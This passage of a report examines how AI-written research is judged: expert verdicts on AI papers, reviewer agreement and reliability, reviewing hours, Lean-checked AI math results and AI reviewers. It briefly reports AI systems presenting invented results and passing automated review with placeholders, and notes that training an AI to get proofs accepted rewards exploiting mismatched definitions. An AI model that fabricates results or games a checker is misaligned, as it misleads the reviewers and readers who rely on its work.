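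Reviewers reported invented or unsupported claims in 59% of all reviews. The share of papers may differ, because reviewers of the same paper could disagree. The AI-Researcher paper passed the automated review even though it still had placeholders for the names of datasets and measures. Reviewers criticized Agent Laboratory's papers for testing methods only on synthetic data, a fault the two case studies share.

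Two thirds of the reviews of CycleResearcher's papers reported no invented content. But the system only writes text and runs no experiments, so any results it presents as its own are invented. At least some of its papers did present results, since reviewers complained of contradictory claims about speed and of duplicated tables. Experts who see only the text can therefore miss invented results, even when they know that a machine wrote the paper and are asked about hallucinations.

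Human reviewers gave much harsher verdicts than the AI reviewers, but their scores were not always much lower. The AI reviewers gave Agent Laboratory's papers a median score of about 3.5, which was already low. Regression to the mean also made some drop in score likely, because the ten papers had been selected for their high AI scores.

### Why the verdicts differ

| | Two case studies | Medical AI Scientist | MLReplicate |
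|---|---|---|---|
| AI papers read by experts | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Main models | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5 | o3-mini, GPT-4o, CycleResearcher-12B |
| Reviewers | An author of the human paper on the same question | Ten specialists in medical AI | Three machine learning researchers per paper |
| Blind to AI authorship | No | Yes | No |
| How the papers were chosen | One main run per question | Written on one standard task | Accepted by AI reviewers |
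| Human papers for comparison | None in the review | 15 | None in the review |
| What reviewers gave | Scores and a verdict | Scores on five criteria | Scores, a verdict and a check for invented claims |

The tasks are a more likely explanation for the pattern than the strength of the model. The case studies required agents to decide what would count as a good answer, while retinopathy grading has an established measure of success. Claude Opus 4.8 is the newest model in the table, but its papers got a 2 and a 1. Results from psychology also support this explanation. In *Closing the Empirical Loop*, Wehr, Rideaux and colleagues (2026) gave an AI system established memory and imagery tasks, and it ran three studies with data from 288 people. They concluded that its rigour was comparable to that of experienced researchers, but that it was weaker on conceptual nuance and theoretical interpretation.

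Blinding could also explain part of the difference. Reviewers in the only blind study of the three gave the most favorable verdict, and MLReplicate's instruction not to be charitable may have made its reviewers harsher. None of the three studies ran a random-label test, so the size of any blinding effect is unknown.

The review forms affect what can be concluded from the scores. Africa gave the Personas paper 3 out of 4 for originality and still rejected it. The retinopathy experts gave no overall verdict, so a paper with one fatal flaw could still have looked respectable in their scores. *Camyla* (2026) moved even further from ordinary reviewing by having senior researchers blindly rate structured summaries of AI-written papers on medical imaging and of 90 published papers. The AI work scored between the top two tiers of journals, but summaries hide the dense prose and missing detail that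 reviewers in the case studies disliked.

Readers can judge how strict the reviewers were only in studies where they also scored human papers. In the retinopathy study, for example, published work averaged only 3.68 out of 5 for coverage. Africa and Nguyen might also have scored a human team's answer to their question harshly, though scores of 1 and 2 would be low for almost any serious submission. Kirgis and colleagues have released the agent's Personas paper, so other experts can check whether they agree.

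## How far expert reviewers agree with one another

Nearly all the results so far depend on expert ratings, but experts who read the same work often score it very differently. Si and colleagues found that in their 2024 ratings of ideas, one set of reviewers agreed with another 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. Reviewers of finished papers agree more often, though the published figures exaggerate the difference.

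### Splitting the reviewers in half

Si and colleagues randomly split each idea's reviewers into two halves. They used the first half's scores to pick out the top and bottom quarter of all ideas, then checked whether the second half's scores sorted those ideas the same way. Common measures of agreement work best when the same people review many of the same works, but few pairs of reviewers in this study had many ideas in common.

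Suppose there are eight ideas, and the two halves score them as follows.

| Idea | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 8 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Second half | 7 | 4 | 6 | 3 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 2 |

The first half ranks A and B in its top quarter and G and H in its bottom quarter. The second half's median score is 5.5, so ideas above that count as good and ideas below it count as bad. Si and colleagues used the median this way when they tested language models on the same ideas. The second half agrees that A is good and that G and H are bad, but it rates B as bad. The two halves therefore agree on three of the four ideas, or 75%. This figure varies with the random split, so Si and colleagues averaged it over 20 splits.

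The study had 130 distinct ideas, so each split tested about 65. With 65 ideas, random guessing would often produce a figure six points away from 50%. Averaging 20 splits removes only some of this noise, because every split reuses the same 298 reviews. The true agreement could therefore be very close to chance.

For comparison, Si and colleagues give agreement rates of 66.0% for papers at NeurIPS 2021 and 71.9% for 1,200 submissions on language models at ICLR 2024. The NeurIPS figure comes from a different calculation. Yamada and colleagues, who use it as a benchmark for their AI reviewer, explain that it compares two committees' decisions on the same papers. The second committee accepted 99 of the 206 papers that the first accepted (48.1%) and rejected 462 of the 558 that the first rejected (82.8%). The average of these two rates is 65.4%, and using the average prevents a committee from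 scoring well just by rejecting nearly everything. The published figure is slightly higher, probably because it comes from a random sample with equal numbers of accepted and rejected papers.

Agreement was harder for the NeurIPS committees because they had to agree on borderline papers too, whereas the idea study left out the middle half. But each committee usually had four reviewers (Huang, 2026, *The Review Lottery*), as well as an area chair and a discussion, while half of an idea's reviewers often meant just one person. ICLR papers typically have about four reviews, so each half had about two. Their public scores are the ones reviewers settled on after seeing each other's reviews and the authors' replies.

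### Two committees for the same papers

NeurIPS has twice sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. Cortes and Lawrence ran the first experiment as program chairs in 2014 and describe it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). They divided the reviewers into two groups at random and the area chairs by hand, so that both groups covered the necessary subjects. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger repeat by the 2021 chairs, who recruited twice the usual number of reviewers for each chosen paper and split them at random between two copies. The committees didn't know that a second copy existed, but the submitting authors did and had to answer each set of reviews separately.

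| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Neither committee accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Share of papers with split decisions | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Share expected if committees accepted papers at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Share of accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.4% | 50.6% |

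The last row attracted the most attention because it means a new set of reviewers would have replaced about half of the accepted papers. The 2014 figure is very uncertain, since it rests on only about 43 acceptances per committee, but the 2021 figure is nearly the same. Decisions also show no sign of having become noisier between the two experiments, although annual submissions grew more than fivefold.

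The 23.0% for 2021 slightly understates how often the committees disagreed, because it counts as agreements 118 papers that authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews. Without those papers, the committees disagreed on 26.6%. Some authors also wrote replies only for the copy with better scores, which may have affected the results somewhat.

Compared with random decisions, the committees reduced reversals by about a third for both accepted and rejected papers. Each committee accepted only 14.9% of the papers the other rejected, but this doesn't show that committees are good at rejecting and bad at accepting. Most papers get rejected, so random decisions would also produce a low figure (22.7%).

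The committees agreed least about which papers were best. One chose 29 papers for talks or other special attention and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists. Random choice would have produced an overlap of about one. This is discouraging for anyone who wants reviewers to find the few outstanding ideas in a large pool.

### Choosing the better of two works

Experts in Ideation Arena, who chose between two proposals, didn't agree much either. Chen and colleagues had at least two experts judge each of 3,888 pairs, and the experts agreed on overall quality 56.8% of the time. If one expert called a tie and the other picked a winner, that counted as half an agreement. Chance would give about 50.6%. Agreement on the separate criteria was slightly lower, from 53.8% for feasibility to 56.5% for significance. Small pilots in biology and physics, with four experts each, averaged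 53.9% and 55.6% agreement.

Chen and colleagues also report a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.6, which sounds much better. Alpha compares the disagreement observed, $D_o$, with the disagreement expected by chance, $D_e$:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. If experts agreed 56.8% of the time and chance would give 50.6%, then the observed disagreement ($D_o$) is 43.2%, the disagreement expected by chance ($D_e$) is 49.4%, and alpha should be about 0.13. Chen and colleagues don't explain how they got 0.61, though they may have calculated it on something other than the individual verdicts. The 56.8% is easier to interpret and fits better with other studies.

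Reviewers of papers agree somewhat more often on a similar test. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) used reviews of 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences in several fields. For pairs of papers from the same conference, it checked whether two sets of reviewers preferred the same one. They did 61.0% of the time, excluding ties. The two papers in a pair usually had different reviewers, so a generous reviewer could make the weaker paper look better. Agreement would probably be higher if the same people had read both.

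There is less evidence on AI-written papers. *FARS* (2026) compares the highest and lowest ratings that volunteer reviewers gave to each of 95 papers by an automated research system, and describes the gaps as similar to those at ordinary conferences. This doesn't necessarily mean that the reviewers could tell better papers from worse ones as well as conference reviewers can, because if the papers were all about equally good, the ratings could be close together without showing which was best.

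### How many reviews would be enough?

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the works. Si and colleagues don't report it for the 2024 ideas, so the rough estimate below is this report's own, calculated from their published tables.

Suppose each novelty score is the average an idea would get from a very large number of reviewers, plus an error specific to that review. Averaging several reviews of each idea shrinks the errors but keeps the differences between ideas. So if these averages vary much less than single scores, most of the variation in single scores must be error.

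For human ideas, single scores had a standard deviation of 1.79 and idea averages had one of 1.26. There were 119 reviews of 49 ideas, or about 2.43 each. Write $I$ for the variance (the standard deviation squared) that comes from the ideas and $E$ for the variance that comes from errors. Then

$$I + E = 1.79^2 \approx 3.20 \qquad\text{and}\qquad I + \frac{E}{2.43} = 1.26^2 \approx 1.59$$

Solving these gives $E \approx 2.75$ and $I \approx 0.46$. The reliability of one review is therefore $0.46 / 3.20$, or about 0.14, so about six sevenths of the variation in single novelty scores did not come from differences between the ideas.

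The same calculation gives 0.32 for the AI ideas that Claude ranked highest. For the hand-picked AI ideas it gives slightly less than zero, which can be read as zero because a true reliability can't be negative. These differences probably don't mean much. With only 49 ideas per group, the estimate for human ideas could easily be off by 0.15 in either direction, and all three groups could have the same reliability, somewhere between 0.1 and 0.2.

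If one review has reliability $r$, the average of $k$ independent reviews has reliability

$$R_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

This is the Spearman–Brown formula. $R_k$ is also the expected correlation between the averages of two separate groups of $k$ reviewers. At $r = 0.14$, two reviews give a reliability of 0.25, four give 0.39 and ten give 0.62. It takes about 25 reviews to reach 0.8, a common standard for decisions about individual cases. Each idea in the 2024 study received two to four reviews.

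The formula also makes the other agreement figures comparable. The table uses it to estimate the reliability of one review from each figure. These estimates are rough too, and assume that scores are roughly bell-shaped and that each side of the comparison had one reviewer for the ideas, two for ICLR and four for NeurIPS.

| Works judged | Published figure | Reliability of one review | Reviews needed for 0.8 |
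|---|---|---|---|
| Human ideas, 2024 | Spread of novelty scores | 0.14 | 25 |
| AI ideas ranked by Claude, 2024 | Spread of novelty scores | 0.32 | 9 |
| All ideas, 2024 | 56.1% agreement between halves | 0.12 | 30 |
| NeurIPS 2021 papers | Correlation of 0.575 between committees' average first scores | 0.25 | 12 |
| ICLR 2024 papers on language models | 71.9% agreement between halves | 0.27 | 11 |
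| Papers at 46 conferences | 61.0% agreement on pairs | 0.34 | 8 |

On these estimates, a single review of a paper is perhaps twice as reliable as a single review of an idea, which makes sense because a paper has results. But much of the gap between 56.1% and the conference figures comes from the difference in the number of reviewers. If single reviewers were compared using the idea study's measure, agreement would be about 63% at NeurIPS and 64% at ICLR.

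Other estimates for papers vary a lot more. Cortes and Lawrence fitted a model to about 6,000 scores from 2014 and concluded that, after correcting for generosity, half of the variation reflected the paper and half reflected the individual reviewer's opinion. They see this as consistent with the correlation of 0.55 between the two committees. But that correlation is between averages of at least three reviews, while their estimate of one half is for single reviews. If single reviews had a reliability of 0.5, the formula gives an expected correlation of 0.75 between the committees' averages.

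In Huang's model, paper quality explains 38% to 58% of the variation in scores, depending on the year. When Huang used the model to simulate two committees of four, they disagreed on 21.9% of papers, but the real NeurIPS committees disagreed on 26.6%. One possible reason for the mismatch is that reviewers of the same paper influence one another. They then agree more with each other than with outsiders, and this agreement gets counted as quality in the model. Huang raises the same problem with ICLR's public scores, which reviewers can revise after discussion. Sakana AI reported in 2024 that two reviewers' scores for the same ICLR 2022 paper had a correlation of only 0.14. Its sample of 500 papers is too large for chance to explain the gap between that and Huang's estimates, and the cause is unclear. The NeurIPS experiments are more trustworthy than either because the two committees never spoke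 to each other.

### Why comparing groups still works

Despite so much noise, the 2024 study could find a difference between human and AI ideas because it compared averages over 49 ideas and more than 100 reviews. Independent errors mostly cancel out in averages over that many reviews.

By the estimate above, a human idea's average score typically differed from its true level by about 1.1 points, while the true levels of different ideas typically varied by only about 0.7. The differences between individual ideas' scores were therefore mostly noise. But the average for all 49 human ideas had a standard error of 0.18, and the AI ideas' average was about as precise. The novelty gap between the two averages was 0.76.

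In Ideation Arena, too, experts barely agreed on individual pairs, but their thousands of verdicts together produced a stable ranking of the 24 systems. When Chen and colleagues repeatedly dropped half of the experts at random, the new rankings had an average correlation of 0.98 with the original.

So these studies can show which source of ideas reviewers prefer, but they are a poor guide to which idea to work on. If the mean score from 2.4 reviews has a reliability of 0.28, an idea that scores two points above average would probably score only about half a point above average with many more reviews. A laboratory choosing one idea out of several hundred would do better to get more reviews of a short list than to trust the top score. The low reliability also partly explains why ratings of ideas hardly predicted the scores of the finished projects.

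Averaging reviewers' scores only reduces errors that differ from reviewer to reviewer. If most reviewers overrate the same kind of idea, adding reviewers will make the average more precise, but it will still be too high.

### Agreeing and being right

Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that both accept papers based on their number of references. The committees would agree perfectly, but their decisions would be worthless.

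In a less extreme case, the three original reviewers of "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification" all gave it the same novelty score and missed the earlier paper it matches. Reviewers may also share a liking for fluent writing, technical detail or unfamiliar terms, all of which language models produce easily. In the follow-up by Si and colleagues, reviewers' early enthusiasm for the AI ideas as a group disappeared after the experiments. Collecting 25 reviews per idea would have made the 2024 scores much more reliable, but it would not have corrected that mistake.

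Reviewers' accuracy is hard to test because there is no agreed list of good papers, so Cortes and Lawrence used citations as a substitute. Seven years after the 2014 conference, they found essentially no correlation (0.05) between the scores of the 414 accepted papers and their citation counts. For the rejected papers they could trace, the correlation was 0.22. They conclude that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. The most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted papers.

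This evidence is only suggestive, because citations also depend on fashion and on who the authors are, and because accepted papers have a narrower range of scores, which weakens any correlation. Reviewers' confidence in their own reviews had a correlation of 0.25 with an accepted paper's citations, much higher than the score did. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clear papers make reviewers confident and also get cited more.

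They also argue that if reviewers are bound to make mistakes, it may be better for them to make different ones. An unusual kind of paper can eventually be accepted if reviewers' tastes vary, but it will be rejected every time if they all share a prejudice against it. Training a conference's reviewers to score alike could therefore make its decisions more consistent but less fair.

### How much of the disagreement is legitimate?

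Some of what these calculations treat as error may be reasonable disagreement. One researcher may want a bold idea that will probably fail, while another wants a modest one that will work, and their average may describe a preference that nobody has. Cortes and Lawrence warn against trying to remove this subjective element from reviewing.

After the 2021 experiment, Beygelzimer and colleagues asked area chairs and senior area chairs about the 203 papers on which the committees had split, and received answers about 99 of them. In 48% of the responses, the chair said the paper was borderline and the committees hadn't really disagreed. In 45%, the chair stood by their own committee's decision, and in the remaining 7%, the chair thought the other committee had been right. In a separate survey, even co-authors disagreed about a third of the time on which of their joint papers was better. They knew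 the papers well, so careless reading is unlikely to explain much of their disagreement.

Differences in taste don't explain all disagreements between reviewers. In some split decisions, one committee had found a wrong proof, a flawed method or closely related earlier work that the other had missed. Missing such problems is the kind of reviewing error that matters most for AI-written papers, which can look sound even when their experiments are broken.

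Cortes and Lawrence suggest scoring clarity, rigour, significance and originality separately, then combining the scores by an agreed rule, so that reviewers can't each apply their own weights. This probably wouldn't make reviewers agree much more about research ideas. The 2024 study already used separate criteria with detailed descriptions of each score, and the experts in Ideation Arena agreed no better on single criteria than on overall quality.

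Asking the same reviewers to score the same work again a few months later would help separate taste from error. A reviewer with unusual but stable preferences should give roughly the same score twice. If reviewers disagreed with their own earlier scores almost as much as with each other's, taste would be a poor explanation for the disagreement. Neither the 2024 idea study nor the NeurIPS experiments included such a test, so how much of the disagreement better reviewing could remove can't be determined from their reliability estimates.

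## How much expert time the judging takes

Averaging more reviews makes a verdict more reliable, but it takes more expert time. The two studies by Si and colleagues recorded how long people worked and what the organisers paid them.

### Measured hours and pay

The totals below come from multiplying the published averages and pay rates.

| Task | Amount | Average time | Total hours | Total pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
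| Writing human ideas | 49 ideas | 5.5 hours | about 270 | $19,700 |
| Reviewing ideas | 298 reviews | 31.7 minutes | about 157 | $7,450 |
| Carrying out ideas | 43 projects | 112.6 hours (human ideas), 93.7 hours (AI ideas) | about 4,400 | $114,000 |
| Reviewing finished projects | 181 reviews | 52.5 minutes | about 158 | $9,050 |

Reviewers earned $25 for each idea (roughly $47 an hour) and $50 for each finished project (roughly $57 an hour). In the execution study, Si and colleagues paid participants $20 an hour plus $600 for finishing, or about $26 an hour. Together, the two studies took about 5,000 hours of paid work and cost about $150,000. These totals exclude computing costs, the organisers' time and any hours the 23 dropouts worked.

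Reviewing took about 6% of the 5,000 hours. The two rounds of reviewing took almost the same total time, but the first covered 130 distinct ideas and the second only 43 projects. Reviewers therefore spent a combined average of about 1.2 hours on each idea and about 3.7 hours on each project, in addition to the hundred or so hours someone spent carrying out the project.

Reviewers of ideas spent about half an hour on each review, on average. Their reviews averaged 232 words, close to the 247-word average for the strengths and weaknesses sections of ICLR 2024 conference reviews on similar subjects. Review times ranged from five minutes, which is barely enough to read a thousand-word proposal, to two hours.

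### Estimating the hours for a larger pile

The number of reviewer hours, $H$, is

$$H = N \times k \times t$$

where $N$ is the number of items, $k$ the number of reviews per item and $t$ the time per review. The table applies this to two collections of AI work from earlier in the report. These are estimates, and they assume that reviewers would work at the speeds measured in the two studies.

| Material | Items | Reviews each | Time per review | Estimated reviewer hours |
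|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct ideas from the 2024 generator, seven topics | 1,400 | 3 | 31.7 minutes | 2,200 |
| All complete papers at Agents4Science | 253 | 3 | 52.5 minutes | 660 |
| Agents4Science papers that passed the AI reviewers | 79 | 1 | 52.5 minutes | 70 |

Reviewing all 1,400 ideas three times each would have taken about 14 times as long as the reviewing Si and colleagues paid for, and would have cost $105,000 at the same rate. A dependable score for a single idea needs roughly 25 reviews, which would bring the total for all 1,400 to about 18,500 hours.

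Reviewers could save time by giving every idea one review, dropping the lower-scoring half and giving the rest two more reviews. This would take about 1,500 hours, compared with 2,200 for three reviews of every idea. But if a single review has a reliability of only 0.14, the first cut would remove about a quarter of the ideas that truly belong in the top tenth. Three reviews of every idea would also miss many of them, so the time saved may still justify the two-stage process.

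The Agents4Science organisers saved roughly 590 hours by screening papers with AI reviewers and then getting one human review for each of the 79 that passed. A blind check of 30 randomly chosen rejected papers, with one review each, would have added only about 26 hours, so saving expert time is a weak reason for not knowing how many good papers the AI reviewers rejected.

The estimates are most sensitive to $t$. The 52.5 minutes comes from reviews of short papers, often only four pages long, by people who had the code but weren't expected to audit it. Kirgis and colleagues spent more than a hundred hours reading the logs of a few agent runs. Inspecting the 253 papers at Agents4Science that closely would take about 7,600 hours, even at 30 hours per paper. Reading of that kind would reveal a broken experiment, so the lower estimates are for a fairly shallow check.

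### More reviewers, but not less waiting

Reviewer hours can be divided among more people. Elapsed time, the calendar time until a verdict exists, shrinks much less. If $n$ reviewers each give $w$ hours a week, then

$$T \approx T_0 + \frac{H}{n \times w}$$

where $T$ is the elapsed time in weeks and $T_0$ is the time for recruitment and any experiments that must finish first.

Reviewers in the 2024 study had a week and wrote an average of 3.8 reviews each, which is about two hours of work. At that pace, the same 79 people would need 14 weeks to review all 1,400 ideas three times. A group of 1,100 could do it in one week, but finding that many qualified people would take much longer than finding 79.

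Si and colleagues struggled to find even 79 experts. They advertised in a Slack channel with 1,426 language researchers, handed out name cards at a conference and wore T-shirts with sign-up links. For logistical reasons, they could accept only people in the United States. They describe the evaluation as "year-long", although participants spent only about 430 hours writing and reviewing. For the execution study, the organisers also interviewed candidates and gave participants three months to do about a hundred hours of work, or roughly eight hours a week.

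Some of this delay is avoidable. A laboratory that keeps a standing panel of reviewers doesn't have to recruit for every study, and higher pay might persuade reviewers to start on the first day of the week instead of the last. But adding reviewers doesn't shorten the time each one needs to read carefully, and if they need experimental results, they have to wait for those too.

### When review sets the pace

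Whether this slows down AI-run research depends on what the system needs before it can take its next step.

A system that writes a paper in 15 hours, about what The AI Scientist sometimes needed, would be idle more than 90% of the time if it had to wait a week for a verdict before starting the next one. It could work on other papers while it waits, but a queue would form whenever the papers needed more hours of review each week than the reviewers could give. A system that produced 20 papers a week, with three reviews of each, would need about 26 reviewers giving two hours each per week.

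Review matters much less when an experiment produces a score that the system can use directly. In the 2026 follow-up by Si, Yang and colleagues, models searched for faster ways to train a small language model. Training time showed whether an idea had worked, so nobody had to read hundreds of proposals during the search, and people could look at the winner at the end. Review is also a minor delay when the experiments are slow. In the execution study, participants had three months for their projects, so a week of reviewing would have added less than a tenth to that time. Similarly, a month of peer review adds little to a trial that follows patients for two years.

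As experiments get faster, review takes up a larger share of expert time. Each project in the execution study took about 106 hours of expert work, including execution and review. If an AI had done all the execution equally well, only the 3.7 hours of review would have remained. Saving more human time would then have required reviewing less or automating the review.

As AI speeds up the early stages of research, work can pile up at the later ones. Some hypotheses may wait for reviewers, but others may wait for laboratory time or money, which more reviewers wouldn't provide.

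### The load on conferences in 2026

AI-written papers arrive at conferences that were already growing quickly. AAAI's 2026 conference received nearly 29,000 submissions from 75,000 authors, about twice as many submissions as the year before. Verma reports that its program committee tripled to 28,000 people. The organisers removed submissions that broke the rules, and each of the remaining 22,977 papers got at least two human reviews.

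At 52.5 minutes per review, two reviews of each paper would take about 40,000 hours, or less than an hour and a half per committee member. This estimate is low because conference papers are longer than the ones in the execution study and many got more than two reviews. Even if the true figure is five times as high, each member would have a day's work.

ICML 2026 had over 24,000 papers and 17,000 reviewers. With three reviews per paper, each reviewer would have had about four to write.

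Large conferences can still find people, and AAAI's committee grew faster than its submissions, but they lack experienced people. The NeurIPS chairs gave this as the reason they had recruited so many first-time area chairs. A conference that can triple its committee in a year still can't triple the number of people who know a particular subject well enough to notice that an "untested" method appeared in 2023 under another name.

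The growth in committees also depends on who writes the papers. More human-written submissions usually mean more authors, whom conferences can ask to review. An AI-generated paper also has to be read, but it adds no potential reviewers except perhaps the person who ran the system.

These amounts of time are tiny compared with peer review as a whole. *A billion-dollar donation* (Aczel, Szaszi and Holcombe, 2021) estimated that researchers worldwide spent more than 100 million hours on peer review in 2020. Ten thousand AI-written papers with three reviews each would add about 26,000 hours at the speed measured in the execution study. But reviewers need to know the subject. A cardiologist with free time can't review for a workshop on prompting, and a large number of papers on one narrow topic could take up all the reviewing time of the few dozen people who know it.

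### Hundreds of mathematical results in a day

Mathematics is a useful contrast with machine learning because a computer can do part of the reviewer's job. Mathematics also had the largest single batch of AI-written research in 2026.

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems, produced mostly by an unreleased model. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems. Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the average at about three hours of computing per result, at a cost of very roughly $100 to $1,000.

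Refereeing is far slower. Melissa Lee writes in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) that experts can take years to review some of the longer technical papers. A referee has to follow every step, because one error can invalidate the whole argument. Bad writing makes this even slower. One of Lee's senior colleagues tried to read the paper solving one of his favourite problems and said that, as a journal editor, he would have rejected it immediately.

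Eight months earlier, experts could not avoid this reading. When OpenAI published its model's attempts at ten research problems in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), it wrote that correctness was "hard to establish without expert review". But Leech and colleagues report that 42% of the October papers had a complete proof in Lean, a programming language in which people or AI systems write mathematics so precisely that a small program can check every step. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a higher figure, around 45%, because it counts papers with any Lean code.

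By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues call normal for mathematics at this level. The three papers that Xena lists as retracted had a sign error, and none of them came with Lean code. A tired referee can miss a sign error late in a long paper, but a proof checker catches it.

### What a proof checker can't check

A Lean proof guarantees that the conclusion follows from the definitions. It doesn't guarantee that the definitions mean what a reader thinks they mean.

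Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone's Lean file defined "prime" as "odd number", the proof would take a few lines and the computer would accept it, but it would only show that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two odd numbers. Real mismatches are much subtler, and training an AI system to get proofs accepted rewards it for finding them.

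An expert therefore still has to read the statement and every definition it relies on, but this can take very little work. One of the October papers proves, over 199 pages, that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros in a region where nobody had been able to rule them out. A referee who trusts the checker can closely read the nine-line formal statement instead of the full proof. The statement uses the definition of the zeta function from Lean's standard library, so Leech and colleagues see little room for rigging.

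The check takes longer when a file introduces its own definitions, and many of the October results had not yet been checked. On 10 October, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. More than a month after the release, Xena noted that the necessary tests had still not been done systematically. Xena rejects both the view that Lean code settles everything and the view that it means nothing because Lean once had a serious bug.

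Even this reduced task would take about 1,250 hours if 42% of the 372 results, or about 156, have complete Lean proofs and matching each statement takes one working day. One day is a guess, and is surely too long for the nine-line statement. The results without complete Lean proofs still need a conventional referee.

### Five experts and one theorem

OpenAI's proof about Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind the strong nuclear force, shows how long the remaining work can take for one important result. The proof's conclusion is that the theory exists as a well-defined mathematical object, which is one half of a famous prize problem. OpenAI gave the proof to five experts, chaired by the physicist David Gross.

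On 27 October, the committee announced that it would not publish the 1,147 pages until it was sure they were right, and warned that this would take time (Lausson, 2026, *1 147 pages d'une complexité « redoutable »*, Numerama). A week later, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that they were checking whether the definitions and statements in the Lean proof matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and whether the formal version agreed with the ordinary written one. They were not checking the logic line by line.

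The first release, on 10 November, was missing part of the material, according to Lausson's *Après des semaines de frustration chez les mathématiciens, la preuve secrète d'OpenAI* (2026). By 25 November, the committee had finished with OpenAI's first submission and released everything else it had, marked as unassessed. The first results took two weeks to come out, and the whole episode lasted about a month. These dates don't show how many hours the committee worked, but even a month is very quick for a proof of that length.

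The month of review was worthwhile because it exposed a problem that checking the proof in Lean would have missed. Douglas and colleagues wrote that a computer settles whether a formal proof is valid, and that the hard question was "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". The formal theorem that OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim was slightly too weak to show that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee had to formulate stronger tests, which the submission then passed.

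The committee also found that OpenAI's submission did not properly credit the earlier work its construction builds on. Proof checkers don't detect missing credit, so finding the source of an idea takes someone who knows the literature. Gupta and Pruthi's experts had to do the same work when they searched for the original sources of AI-generated research proposals.

People also have to judge importance. Everyone can agree that the 199-page zeta paper is correct and still disagree about how much of it is new. Leech and colleagues quote one reaction that its ideas contain "nothing much" that is original, and another from a mathematician who called it a very strong result of a kind nobody had expected to see proved on its own. Reviewers of machine learning papers also disagree about novelty and significance, and a certificate of correctness wouldn't settle those disagreements either.

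The committee's delay also kept other mathematicians from reading a proof they wanted to see. Douglas and colleagues still think a short, fixed hold is worthwhile, and compare it with the few days that moderators take to examine papers before a preprint server posts them. But they decided that a group like theirs shouldn't set such a policy for itself, and that until physicists had discussed the policy, they would no longer delay releases. They plan to recruit more experts, but can't promise to review everything people send them.

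Most AI-written papers so far have been about machine learning, where experts get no comparable help with correctness. Rerunning the code can show that an experiment produces the reported number, but not that the experiment tests the claim. The code behind Sakana AI's workshop paper ran properly even though the test data overlapped with the training data.

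## Whether AI reviewers can take over the work

AI reviews are cheap and fast, so AI reviewers could save most of these hours if their judgments were good enough, but in 2024 they weren't. Si and colleagues had language models judge the ideas from their study. The best judge was Claude 3.5 Sonnet comparing ideas in pairs, which agreed with the human reviewers 53.3% of the time, while the reviewers agreed with one another 56.1% of the time. The gap amounts to about two ideas, and both figures are close to the 50% expected from guessing, so the test mainly showed that the ideas were hard to sort.

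Models have improved a lot since then, but more at some parts of a reviewer's job than others. Reviewers look for errors, give scores that help a committee decide, and judge whether the work matters. Current models are good at finding errors, and they score papers about as well as a single human reviewer. There is much less evidence that they can tell which work matters. Hardly any of the evidence on these three tasks comes from AI-written papers.

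### Finding errors

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours grading 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Some criticisms came from the papers' original referees, and the rest came from three models running as agents that could open the supplementary files, read the submitted code and search the web. Scientists in the relevant subfield judged whether each criticism was correct and significant, and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it.

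| Reviewer | Correct | Correct, significant and well supported | Papers on which it matched or beat the top-rated human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 48.2% | |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% | 48.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% | 30.3% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 36.2% | |

The AI reviewers made more mistakes than the best human reviewer on each paper, but a larger share of their correct points were important. The best human is a demanding standard, because the scientists picked that person after reading all the reviews. The models had an advantage because they were limited to five points per paper, and leaving out minor points raises the share of important ones. The typical referee made seven points, and some made dozens. The scientists also knew which reviews were AI-generated.

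The scientists often praised the models for doing tedious work. GPT-5.2 found that a physics paper's equations didn't make clear which of two versions of the method its code had run. The scientist grading that point was impressed and admitted to not regularly checking code because it takes so long. A reviewer that reads code might also have caught the overlap between training and test data in Sakana AI's workshop paper.

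The most common complaint was that the models' reviews didn't reflect what was normal in a field. GPT-5.2's review criticised a particle physics paper for leaving out details needed to reproduce its analysis, but researchers at CERN, the European physics laboratory, keep that material internal and nobody expects them to release it. The reviews also described things as missing when they weren't. Claude's review said an air pollution study had ignored a known bias in climate models, although the study included a procedure to correct it.

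AAAI tried AI reviewing on an entire conference. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) describe how their system reviewed all 22,977 papers in less than a day, for under $1 each. It examined each paper in five stages, using tools to run code and search the web, then criticised and revised its own draft. The pilot saved no expert hours because it replaced no human reviewers.

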